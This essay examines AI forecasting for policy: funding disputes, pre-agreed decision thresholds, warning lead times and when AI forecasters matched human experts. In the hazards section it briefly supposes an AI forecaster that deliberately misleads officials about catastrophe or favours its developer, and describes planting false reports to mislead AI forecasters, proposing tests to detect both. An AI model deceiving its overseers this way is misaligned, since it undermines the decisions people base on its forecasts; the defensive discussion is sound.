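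He gives one example that outsiders can partly check. Forecasters in FRI's 2022 tournament expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years. That forecast helped inspire Coefficient Giving, the grant-maker then known as Open Philanthropy, to invite proposals for better benchmarks. Its announcement cited the tournament. The forecasters badly underestimated how fast scores would rise, but their forecast was still useful because a funder deciding whether to pay for harder tests only needed to know that the existing ones would soon be too easy.

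### Whether AI removes the obstacles

A government that wants a forecast from human superforecasters has to find them, agree on what the question means, wait several weeks and then persuade colleagues to take the answer seriously. Alexander argues that AI forecasters could make all this routine. Rosenberg thinks they may soon make good forecasts more than 100 times cheaper and faster. Officials could also give an AI system confidential documents, which FRI has heard is especially important to them, and ask it to explain its forecast in detail.

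Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* on AI forecasting made a similar case, noting that a record of accuracy is often not enough to convince decision-makers. It therefore asked for tools that explain forecasts and break vague worries into questions, as well as more accurate forecasters.

In *Why forecasting fails decision makers*, a former senior adviser at the British Treasury who now heads the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, says he thinks accuracy was never the obstacle to using forecasts in decisions. He writes that a minister's private office or a senior official would probably send back advice containing a raw percentage as too technical. Some of the ministers he worked with could not read a graph properly, and senior officials often didn't know which risks to look at. People building AI forecasting tools told him that their users wanted help finding the right questions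 more than they wanted probabilities. He also says that the UK has closed its internal forecasting market, by which he presumably means Cosmic Bazaar.

Laura Gilbert, a former data scientist at 10 Downing Street, had a similar experience. *Predicting the Future?* (Pignataro, 2026) reports that policy experts dismissed her models, and that she concluded expert decisions often rest on personal confidence rather than accuracy.

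The former adviser has an interest in this argument, because his organisation runs the kind of workshop he recommends. But his account fits what is known about Cosmic Bazaar, which had no trouble producing forecasts. Making forecasts cheaper will not stop a private office from removing the percentages. AI systems may be more useful for helping officials find questions, although FutureSearch's tests of AI-written questions did not measure their value for decisions. Alexander is also pessimistic, noting that people still post obvious falsehoods that they could quickly check with a chatbot.

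Small differences in probability matter for some decisions. For the finance ministry considering backup systems, the difference between 1% and 4% determines whether it should spend $1 billion. The former adviser therefore goes too far when he says that decision-makers don't care about a 2% improvement in accuracy. He thinks numbers are most useful for showing that two people in the same meeting are 40 points apart. His dismissal of small improvements does fit many political questions, where 45% and 47% would lead to the same decision.

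### The end of Coefficient Giving's Forecasting Fund

Coefficient Giving planned to give $8–10 million to the proposals it received by 6 February 2026. On 25 February it announced it was winding down its Forecasting Fund and would probably support fewer projects than planned. The fund closed on 30 March, but Coefficient Giving still makes key forecasting grants through other funds, such as Navigating Transformative AI.

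Coefficient Giving gave no reason in either notice. A general shortage of money is unlikely to be the reason, because its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports grants of more than $1 billion in 2025 and higher budgets for nearly every fund in 2026. The organisation may have lost confidence in forecasting, or it may have decided that forecasting projects should compete with other work on AI. The continuing grants fit the second explanation somewhat better.

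In *Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it*, Marcus Abramovitch, once the top-ranked forecaster on Manifold, estimates that the effective altruism movement has spent nearly $100 million on forecasting without demonstrably improving any important decision. Donors to other causes can point to results such as malaria deaths prevented or hens freed from cages. He suspects that forecasting keeps its funding because people in the movement enjoy it.

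Rosenberg replies that FRI's benefits are diffuse, like those of a think tank, and that FRI shows its confidential cases to its funders. He also admits he is uncertain whether forecasting research will have enough impact. One commenter objects that most of his defence concerns AI, so FRI should have to compete for money with other AI safety projects, and Rosenberg broadly agrees. Competing with those projects is a demanding but fair test, and more funders may adopt it. EA Funds, for example, has announced a Transformative AI Fund that will also support forecasting.

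The former Treasury adviser agrees that much of the money was misspent, but he wants a larger share of funding to go to implementation. He says he could not find funding for workshops requested by the team that trains the UK's 50,000 policy officials, while funders put tens of millions of dollars into platforms and research.

In *Aggressively reorienting the forecasting community towards AI resilience*, Sempere proposes redirecting forecasting toward AI on a much larger scale. One of his ideas is to put $1 million of liquidity into each of 100 Polymarket questions about AI. He thinks prices backed by money would restrain both people who dismiss AI progress and people who exaggerate it, though he considers other uses of $100 million more efficient. But in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme*, Sempere (2026) acknowledges that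 prediction markets struggle to connect with real decisions and may turn into casinos. Adding liquidity would probably make the prices more accurate without giving any official a reason to act on them.

### A threshold agreed in advance

Sempere has a more promising proposal, in which funders commit money in advance and release it when a trusted forecast reaches 5%, 50% or 75%. A funder might promise $100 million for responding to AI-enabled cyberattacks that cause more than $1 billion in damage. Even someone who thinks such attacks will never happen can agree to this, because they don't expect to pay.

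The finance ministry could make a similar agreement about its backups before it asks for any forecasts.

| Part of the agreement | Example |
|---|---|
| Question | Will an AI-run attack disable hospitals or payments during the years the backups would cover? |
| Forecast | Two named AI forecasters answer every Monday, and a fixed formula combines their answers |
| Threshold | 2%, from the cost-loss rule |
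| Owner | The head of the ministry's resilience unit, who has five working days to act |
| Action | Order the backups with money already set aside |

The minister would approve this plan once and not have to interpret a percentage later, so the private office would have less opportunity to remove it. The named owner could not assume that someone else was dealing with the warning. Setting the money aside would make it harder for the minister to back out when payment is due.

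The ministry would need to involve its officials early. *Forecasting in the Czech public administration* describes a tournament whose organisers first met several times with officials to learn what they needed and how they would use the predictions. An average of 100 forecasters then spent three weeks on each set of questions.

Even if every forecast probability were correct, many purchases would turn out to be unnecessary. Suppose the ministry faced 25 unrelated risks like this one, each with a probability of 4%, and spent $1 billion on protection against each. For $25 billion, it would prevent one loss of $50 billion on average. That is a good result, but about 24 of the 25 purchases would look like false alarms. The agreement should state how many apparent false alarms to expect, or critics may end the scheme after a few quiet years.

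Forecasting errors would cause further false alarms. Suppose the right probability is 1%, but each week there is a 3% chance that the combined forecast comes out above 2% by mistake. The chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.97⁵², or 79%. If the ministry acted only after two high forecasts in a row, the chance would fall to about 4%, but the ministry would act a week later. These figures assume that errors in different weeks are unrelated, but a misleading article that stayed online could affect both forecasts.

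The ministry could also take a cheaper step at a lower threshold. For example, when the forecast reached 1%, it might pay a supplier $20 million to reserve production capacity. A false alarm at that level would cost $20 million, and the reservation would shorten the wait if the risk rose further.

The two AI forecasters may also disagree. If one gives 1% and the other 4%, their simple average is 2.5%, which is high enough to buy. Averaging the log-odds gives 2.01%, barely above the threshold, and taking the lower forecast means not buying. Officials who choose the formula after seeing the forecasts can therefore pick whichever one gives the decision they want. A large gap is worth investigating, because one system may have counted outages caused by ordinary criminals. The owner could have a few days to look for such errors before the formula is applied. Anyone who overrides the result should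 have to write down their own probability and their reasons.

Sempere gives no example of a funder that has made such a commitment, so the rate of false alarms in practice is unknown.

### When to set a forecast aside

People will be most tempted to override a forecast when they dislike it. Alexander asked two AI forecasters how likely it was that the United States and China would sign a treaty to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic verification of what data centres are doing. FutureSearch's system gave 1% and Preseen's gave 2.2%. These low estimates were unwelcome because his movement had recently put its money and energy into bringing about such a treaty.

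He set the forecasts aside because he thought the question was outside the subjects AI forecasters are probably good at. He added that AI experts have sometimes predicted the course of AI better than superforecasters have. But he admitted that it is "a bad look" to reject AI forecasters the first time they seriously challenge his views.

His main reason is somewhat persuasive. AI forecasters have a proven record on questions that resolve within months, but no comparable record on treaties about a new technology. The experts' record is less relevant, because knowing how fast models will improve isn't enough to predict what the Chinese government will sign. It may still matter indirectly, since AI forecasters who underestimate AI progress may also underestimate how alarmed the two governments will become. On the other hand, Gilead's study found that forecasting platforms overestimated the probability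 of events in international relations, which is a reason to give a lower probability.

If Alexander would have quoted the systems' forecast to donors had it been 60%, he can't fairly dismiss 1% because of the type of question. He could avoid this problem by deciding, before he sees any forecasts, which kinds of question he trusts AI forecasters to answer. The lack of a track record makes the right probability more uncertain, but it doesn't show that the probability is higher than 1%. Someone who believes it is 10% needs evidence for that number, such as private knowledge of negotiations.

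Alexander's movement could also accept both forecasts and continue its campaign. The campaign's value to a donor depends on how much it raises the probability of a treaty. If $100 million raised that probability from 1% to 1.5%, the money would be well spent as long as the treaty was worth more than $20 billion. Estimating that half-point increase requires a causal forecast, and AI systems have an even weaker record on those.

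### Hazards of acting on AI forecasts

Hedge funds are the quickest buyers of AI forecasts, Preseen's co-founder Veniamin Veselovsky told Hürriyet Daily News, because they can act fast when they expect a profit. A fund that knew the ministry was close to its threshold could buy up backup equipment before the ministry did. If this raised the price from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, the threshold would rise from 2% to 3%, and a risk of 2.5% would no longer justify the purchase. The ministry can prevent this by agreeing a price with suppliers in advance and keeping its forecasts confidential until it places the order. It should also avoid tying the purchase to the price in a thinly traded prediction market, because a supplier might be able to push that price above 2% for much less than the contract is worth.

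Someone could also plant false information to mislead an AI forecaster. People with money at stake already interfere with evidence. Alexander mentions bettors who threatened journalists to make them cover up information. A supplier or a hostile state could publish false reports of attacks on hospitals, and an AI system that reads hundreds of pages might treat copies of one report as independent evidence. Before spending $1 billion, the ministry's staff should trace the main claims to their original sources and repeat the forecast without the most influential source. If the probability falls from 3% to 1%, they need to verify that source. These checks would not reveal real attacks that someone had concealed, so the ministry also needs confidential reports from hospitals.

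Sempere warns that organisers may distort forecasts by writing leading questions or choosing forecasters who already share their views. The ministry could reduce this risk by asking people outside the unit that wants the money to review the questions and choose the forecasters.

Forecasts can change what they predict. Sempere has noticed that projects are more likely to succeed when people are excited about them, so a widely quoted forecast of 1% might drive away the donors a treaty campaign needs. Forecasting a threat can instead make it less likely. If the ministry buys backups in response, attackers may choose another target, and the original 4% will look too high even if it was right. The ministry should record separate forecasts for buying and not buying, and score only the one for the option it chose. Because attackers can adapt, Sempere also recommends investing in a rapid response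 to unforeseen emergencies.

If many governments rely on the same model, they may all make the same mistake at once. Suppose ten governments each use a forecaster with a 10% chance of missing a coming attack. The chance that all ten miss it is one in 10 billion if their errors are unrelated, but 10% if they share one model. On average one government misses the attack in either case, but if all ten miss it, there may be no prepared government to help the others.

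Spiro found that different companies' models share some biases, which limits the benefit of buying from several companies. Alexander suggests relying on prediction markets in which many AI systems bet against one another. He thinks this would also guard against models that a company or government had deliberately biased. But the market would be a poor check if most of the traders used the same model, so governments should also keep some forecasts that people make without AI.

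The ministry is asking an AI system about the dangers of AI, so the forecast might also be biased in favor of the company that built the system. That company could lose money if a high forecast led to stricter rules. Researchers could test for this bias by having models from several companies forecast safety incidents at each company, then checking whether each model underestimates incidents at its own developer. They could also compare each model's forecasts of AI accidents with its forecasts of accidents in other industries.

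Such tests could reveal a consistent bias, but they would miss a system that forecast ordinary events honestly and misled people only about a catastrophe. Governments making decisions about restricting AI therefore need a separate forecast from people with no financial stake in the answer. The ministry could take a cheap precaution, such as reserving production capacity, when either forecast is high enough, and refuse to cancel any precaution solely because the AI forecast is low.

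## Whether useful warning can come in time

A ministry that has agreed on a threshold and set money aside can still receive its warning too late. A warning helps only if

lead time > time to believe it + time to decide + time to act,

where lead time is the interval between a usable warning and the event. Suppose the finance ministry's staff need one month to check a forecast's sources, the minister needs two to approve the purchase, and the suppliers need 15 to install the backups. The ministry then needs 18 months' warning. If an AI forecaster correctly reports that an attack is likely within four months, the backups will arrive more than a year late.

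Four months is the horizon of the Metaculus Cup, and AI forecasters have earned most of their reputation at about that range. To buy in time, the ministry would have to rely on forecasts made more than four times as far ahead. It could also respond faster. The agreement described in the previous section would cut the time to decide from two months to about a week, and reserving production capacity might shorten the installation by several months.

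### How fast laws arrive

Passing a law usually takes longer than making a purchase, and AI systems improve while legislators work. METR's data suggest that the length of tasks AI can complete doubles every seven months on the older trend and about every four months on the recent one. Over an 18-month legislative process, it would grow by a factor of about 6 at the slower pace and 23 at the faster one. If legislators began when the best model could complete tasks of about three hours with 80% success, as Claude Mythos Preview could, then by the time the law took effect, models would be able to complete tasks of about 18 hours (two working days) or 70 hours (nearly two working weeks).

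Actual AI laws have taken anywhere from one year to more than six.

| Law | Bill introduced or proposed | Duties apply from | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (safety disclosures by large AI developers) | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 months |
| New York's RAISE Act (similar duties) | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 months |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 52 months |
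| EU AI Act, high-risk uses such as hiring | April 2021 | December 2027 | 80 months |

These intervals leave out the time it took to convince people that a law was needed. California's legislature had passed a stricter bill in 2024, which the governor vetoed. The state took 23 months, counting from the introduction of that bill. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the EU's high-risk rules, which were due to apply that August.

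The European Commission proposed the AI Act 19 months before ChatGPT appeared. The proposal had no rules aimed at general-purpose models, and legislators could add some only because they had not yet finished the law. A legislature could avoid needing a new law for each advance by writing duties that take effect when models reach a stated level of capability. But METR already struggles to measure the best models, and a developer would have an incentive to dispute any measurement that brought its model under the law.

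Some indicators give more notice than others. In a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute at the end of 2025, the median expert expected the world's largest class of data centres to grow from 36 gigawatts of capacity in 2024 to 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. At that rate, capacity would double about every four and a half years, and governments can watch the construction. They can learn from it how much computing power is coming, but little about what models will be able to do with it.

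### The delay in testing long-range forecasts

It takes two years to test two-year forecasts. If the ministry collected some in January 2027, it could score them in January 2029, but by then it would probably be using a different model, and the test would accurately measure only the old one. Frontier models have been gaining about 0.9 points a month on Metaculus's scale. At that rate, they would gain about 22 points in two years, which is more than the gap between the best plain model and the Pro Forecasters in spring 2026.

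Even short tests can take months to report. Forecasting in the spring 2026 FutureEval tournament ran from 7 January to 15 April, and Wilson published the results on 2 September, nearly eight months after the start. ForecastBench is faster. The Forecasting Research Institute adds a system to its preliminary leaderboard once 225 of its dataset questions have resolved, typically after about ten days, and to the main leaderboard after 50 days. ForecastBench can report this soon because many of its questions resolve quickly, but this means it mostly tests short-range skill.

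Short-range tests can measure some of the skills that long-range forecasting requires, such as reading questions correctly, finding relevant evidence, using the right units and revising forecasts when news arrives. A system that fails at these over three months is unlikely to succeed over two years. But short tests can't show whether a system knows how a risk will change. For example, they would do little to distinguish a forecaster who expects the risk of a certain kind of attack to stay at 1% a month from one who expects it to start there and double every six months.

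| Deadline | Chance of an attack if the monthly risk stays at 1% | Chance if it doubles every six months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3% | 3% |
| 6 months | 6% | 6% |
| 12 months | 11% | 17% |
| 24 months | 21% | 60% |

In a three-month test, the forecasters would give the same answers and get the same scores. After a year, their forecasts differ by about five percentage points, and it would take a few hundred similar questions with independent outcomes to tell who was right. Most of the disagreement over AI risks is about this kind of acceleration.

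Developers could use the tests they already run to report, for each event that happened, how many days beforehand the forecast first crossed a given threshold, along with the number of false alarms at that threshold. The ministry would learn more from this than from another average Brier score. The comparison of superforecasters at 300 days with ordinary forecasters at 60 is similarly useful because it expresses accuracy as extra warning time.

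### Models and base rates that go out of date

Given the delay, the ministry might prefer to keep an old model whose record it knows. But a model's knowledge stops where its training data end, and there is some evidence that its forecasts get worse as those data age. *Are LLMs Prescient?* (Dai, Teehan and Ren, 2024) describes a benchmark called Daily Oracle, which uses language models to write questions from each day's news. The answer to each question must be in the article and must have been impossible to know before publication. The researchers tested models on 31,510 questions from January 2020 to December 2024.

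Without search, the models' average accuracy fell from 64.7% to 50.7% on true-or-false questions, where guessing gives 50%. On multiple-choice questions with four options it fell from 58.3% to 51.7%. (As proportions of the starting accuracy, these are declines of 21.55% and 11.33%.)

Not all of this decline is a loss of forecasting skill. Most models had probably read about the outcomes of the early questions in training, so they were partly remembering the answers. The decline after training ends is better evidence of lost skill, but it is mixed. GPT-4's accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell by about 4% per year before its training cutoff and 19% per year after it, but its accuracy on true-or-false questions fell more slowly after the cutoff than before. Two models from the company Mistral also scored below 50% on true-or-false questions because they often refused to answer and the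 researchers counted refusals as errors, which exaggerates the average decline.

Search can supply the missing news, but this may not fully solve the problem. When Dai and colleagues gave models five relevant articles from before the answer was known, accuracy often improved but still declined over time. Most models declined somewhat even when they were given the article that contained the answer. The researchers conclude that old training leaves a model worse at understanding new text. Accuracy also fell faster after September 2021 for all the models, including those trained on later data. The researchers suspect this is because training sets contain less text from recent years, but the later questions may also have been harder.

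These models are now obsolete, and the search was a single keyword lookup. Current AI forecasters search repeatedly and probably lose less, though they may still lose some. The ministry therefore has to choose between an old model with a known record and a new one with better information. It could run both on the same open questions for a few months before switching, and keep the old one's forecasts for comparison.

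Base rates go out of date too. The standard prompt for Metaculus's own bots gives "the world changes slowly most of the time" as the reason to put extra weight on the status quo. Daily Oracle offers some support for this in ordinary news, where a word's chance of appearing the next day rose roughly linearly with how often it had appeared in the past 100 days' headlines.

The advice fails when the events being counted are becoming more frequent. If AI-run attacks increase by half every year, the average of the past ten years will be only a fifth of next year's number. A forecaster who used that average could report a 1% risk to the ministry when the right figure was about 5%, above the ministry's 2% threshold. Averaging only the past two years would make the estimate too low by a factor of just 1.8, but two years may contain only a handful of attacks, so chance would affect the count more.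 The faster society changes, the less of its history is useful, and the more forecasters have to depend on their judgment of where the trend is going.

### Predictions of parity

People have also tried to predict when AI itself would become skilled at forecasting. In 2025 the forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected it in one or two. That October, the Forecasting Research Institute agreed with Cowen after extending a linear trend in ForecastBench scores, which were improving by about 0.016 Brier points a year. Metaculus made its own projections in February 2026, when it launched FutureEval.

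| Prediction | Predicted date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FRI: parity on dataset questions | June 2026 (95% interval November 2025 to April 2027) | Reached in May 2026 |
| FRI: parity on market questions | March 2026 (March 2025 to December 2028) | An AI system first ranked above superforecasters by July 2026 |
| FRI: parity overall | November 2026 (December 2025 to January 2028) | No detectable difference by July 2026 |
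| Metaculus: AI passes the Metaculus community | April 2026 | Close, but still behind in May 2026 |
| Metaculus: AI passes the Pro Forecasters | Mid-2027 | No detectable difference between teams in spring or summer 2026 |

FRI's overall date was about four months late, which is a good result for a straight-line forecast but less impressive than it looks, because the interval covered more than two years. FRI also used an easier standard in its July announcement than in its forecast. It had forecast when AI would equal the superforecasters' score, but it announced only that the difference was too small to detect. Good Judgment's objection that the human forecasts dated from 2024 applies to both the forecast and the announcement.

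FRI had also fitted its line to models with basic prompts and no access to news, whereas the systems that reached parity were tournament entries that could use search and other tools. According to Astral Codex Ten, general-purpose models are about six months behind specialised forecasters. If so, they would reach parity around January 2027, slightly later than FRI's date.

The projections in Metaculus (2026) are also for models without scaffolding, so the close results between teams of bots and Pros do not yet show that the mid-2027 date was too late. In July, Alexander added nine months' worth of progress to Metaculus's trend to account for scaffolding, and estimated that the best systems were at about 31 points, against 36 for the Pros. At 0.9 points a month, the systems would catch up in about six months. By this estimate, the Pros should still have been ahead in the summer, and the best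 individual Pros were.

In July, Metaculus forecasters who were following the contest closely gave a 15% chance that a bot would win the summer Cup. A bot won in September, which was the contest's most visible result. This is only slight evidence that the forecasters underestimated the bots, since events with a 15% chance do happen.

The matches between bots and Pros gave almost no warning, because the bots caught up suddenly. FRI's trend line gave more, because it drew on more models and questions. It gave nine months' notice of the July announcement, which is half the time the ministry needs to install its backups.

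### Bringing protective tools forward

If response times are hard to shorten, people could try to make protective tools available sooner. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt, argues for this. Their examples include AI forecasters, systems for negotiating and verifying treaties, automated research on AI safety, and screening that stops people from ordering the DNA of dangerous viruses. They suggest about 30% of people working on existential risk should focus on such tools.

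Companies will build most valuable tools soon after the underlying models make them possible, so Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt do not claim that anyone could bring an important tool forward by decades. But when AI is improving quickly, its capabilities can change a lot in a few months, and getting a tool a few months earlier can also change the order of events. For example, a screening system is much more valuable if it arrives a month before AI makes it easy to design a virus than if it arrives a month after.

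A simple calculation illustrates their argument. Suppose a danger is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next five years, and a project brings the matching protection forward by three months. The project changes which comes first only if the danger arrives in those three months, a chance of 3/60, or 5%. That chance could be worth a lot of money if the harm is large enough. A general speed-up of AI would not help in the same way, because it would bring the danger forward along with the protection.

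One objection is that better general models will deliver the tools anyway. Forethought partly agrees, conceding that efforts to speed up the most profitable or fashionable tools may bring them only weeks or months sooner. AI forecasting fits that description quite well, since hedge funds pay for it, startups compete to provide it, and general-purpose models seem to trail the specialised systems by only half a year. A philanthropist who funded one more forecasting startup might advance the technology by a few weeks, if at all.

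The reply is weaker for work that customers are unlikely to pay for. Hedge funds have little reason to test whether a system can distinguish a 1% chance of catastrophe from 0.1%, or to collect forecasts about 2029 for later scoring. A general model also can't have a two-year track record on the day it is released. Coefficient Giving's decision to close its forecasting fund matters most for projects like these.

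Slow adoption can also keep a forecasting tool from helping in time. An AI forecaster that becomes available six months early doesn't help a ministry that takes 18 months to approve new software. Forethought therefore recommends removing obstacles to adoption as well as building tools. Governments may gain more from removing these obstacles, because they can start approval and training before the best model exists. An official who has already connected one AI forecaster to the ministry's procedures could replace it with a better one in days.

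A further objection is that speeding up useful applications could speed up dangerous AI. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) answers that some applications, such as negotiation tools, are peripheral to core AI progress. Forecasting may be less peripheral. The Forecasting Research Institute regards it as a valuable proxy for general intelligence, and if that is right, training models to forecast might also improve their other abilities. Scaffolds and track records carry less of this risk because they don't change the model itself.

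### Fast and slow timelines

How urgent this is depends on when very capable AI arrives, and forecasters disagree by decades. In FRI's spring 2026 survey of its LEAP panel, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists. Assuming it arrives by then, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters. As of July 2026, about 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus put the first general AI system in October 2032, and about 1,800 put a weaker version in August 2028.

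The AI Futures Project expects faster progress. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead estimate that the length of tasks that AI models can complete doubles every 4 to 4.5 months. Starting from the 16 hours that METR reported for Mythos Preview in May 2026, models would reach 2,000 hours, about a working year for a person, in late 2028. With a doubling every seven months, they would reach that length in mid-2030. These estimates cover only tasks that METR can score and assume a 50% success rate, so reaching 2,000 hours would not mean that AI could replace an employee.

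Some of the disagreement is about definitions. FRI's definition is demanding because it requires AI to outperform a top-tenth professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. If everyone were forecasting the same event, the dates would be closer but probably still years apart.

The forecasters' records are a reason to expect an earlier date than the LEAP median, since that panel has repeatedly underestimated near-term AI progress, but they don't establish how much earlier. The AI Futures Project has overestimated progress, and good performance on benchmarks may take years to change most occupations. Views within the panel also vary widely. On the hard programming benchmark, the top quarter of superforecasters expected a score of at least 60% by 2030, nearly twice the median expert's forecast. The Forecasting Research Institute plans to identify the most accurate forecasters on such questions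 and see what they believe about others. This is a sensible way to use short-range records, although accuracy about next year's benchmarks may not carry over to forecasts for 2040.

The next table shows how the case for urgency changes if a danger is equally likely to arrive at any time within 3, 10 or 25 years.

| Period in which the danger arrives | Chance that a six-month head start for protection changes the order | 18-month laws that could be passed one after another | Two-year forecasting tests that could be completed in turn |
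|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 17% | 2 | 1 |
| 10 years | 5% | 6 | 5 |
| 25 years | 2% | 16 | 12 |

On the 25-year view, a government has time to test AI forecasters properly and correct its first laws. It can also wait for some tools, since better models may soon do the same work for much less money. On the three-year view, it would have the results of at most one two-year test, and an EU-style law would come too late. It would have to act on forecasts with no long-range track record, which favours measures that are cheap, quick to reverse or useful against many threats.

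A government that can't tell whether the 3-year or the 25-year view is right shouldn't simply plan for a date in the middle. If it gives the two views equal weight, a six-month head start has a 9% chance of changing the order of events, and nearly nine-tenths of that chance comes from the 3-year case. So even a government that considers slow progress more likely than fast progress has reason now to reserve production capacity and approve an AI forecaster for official use.
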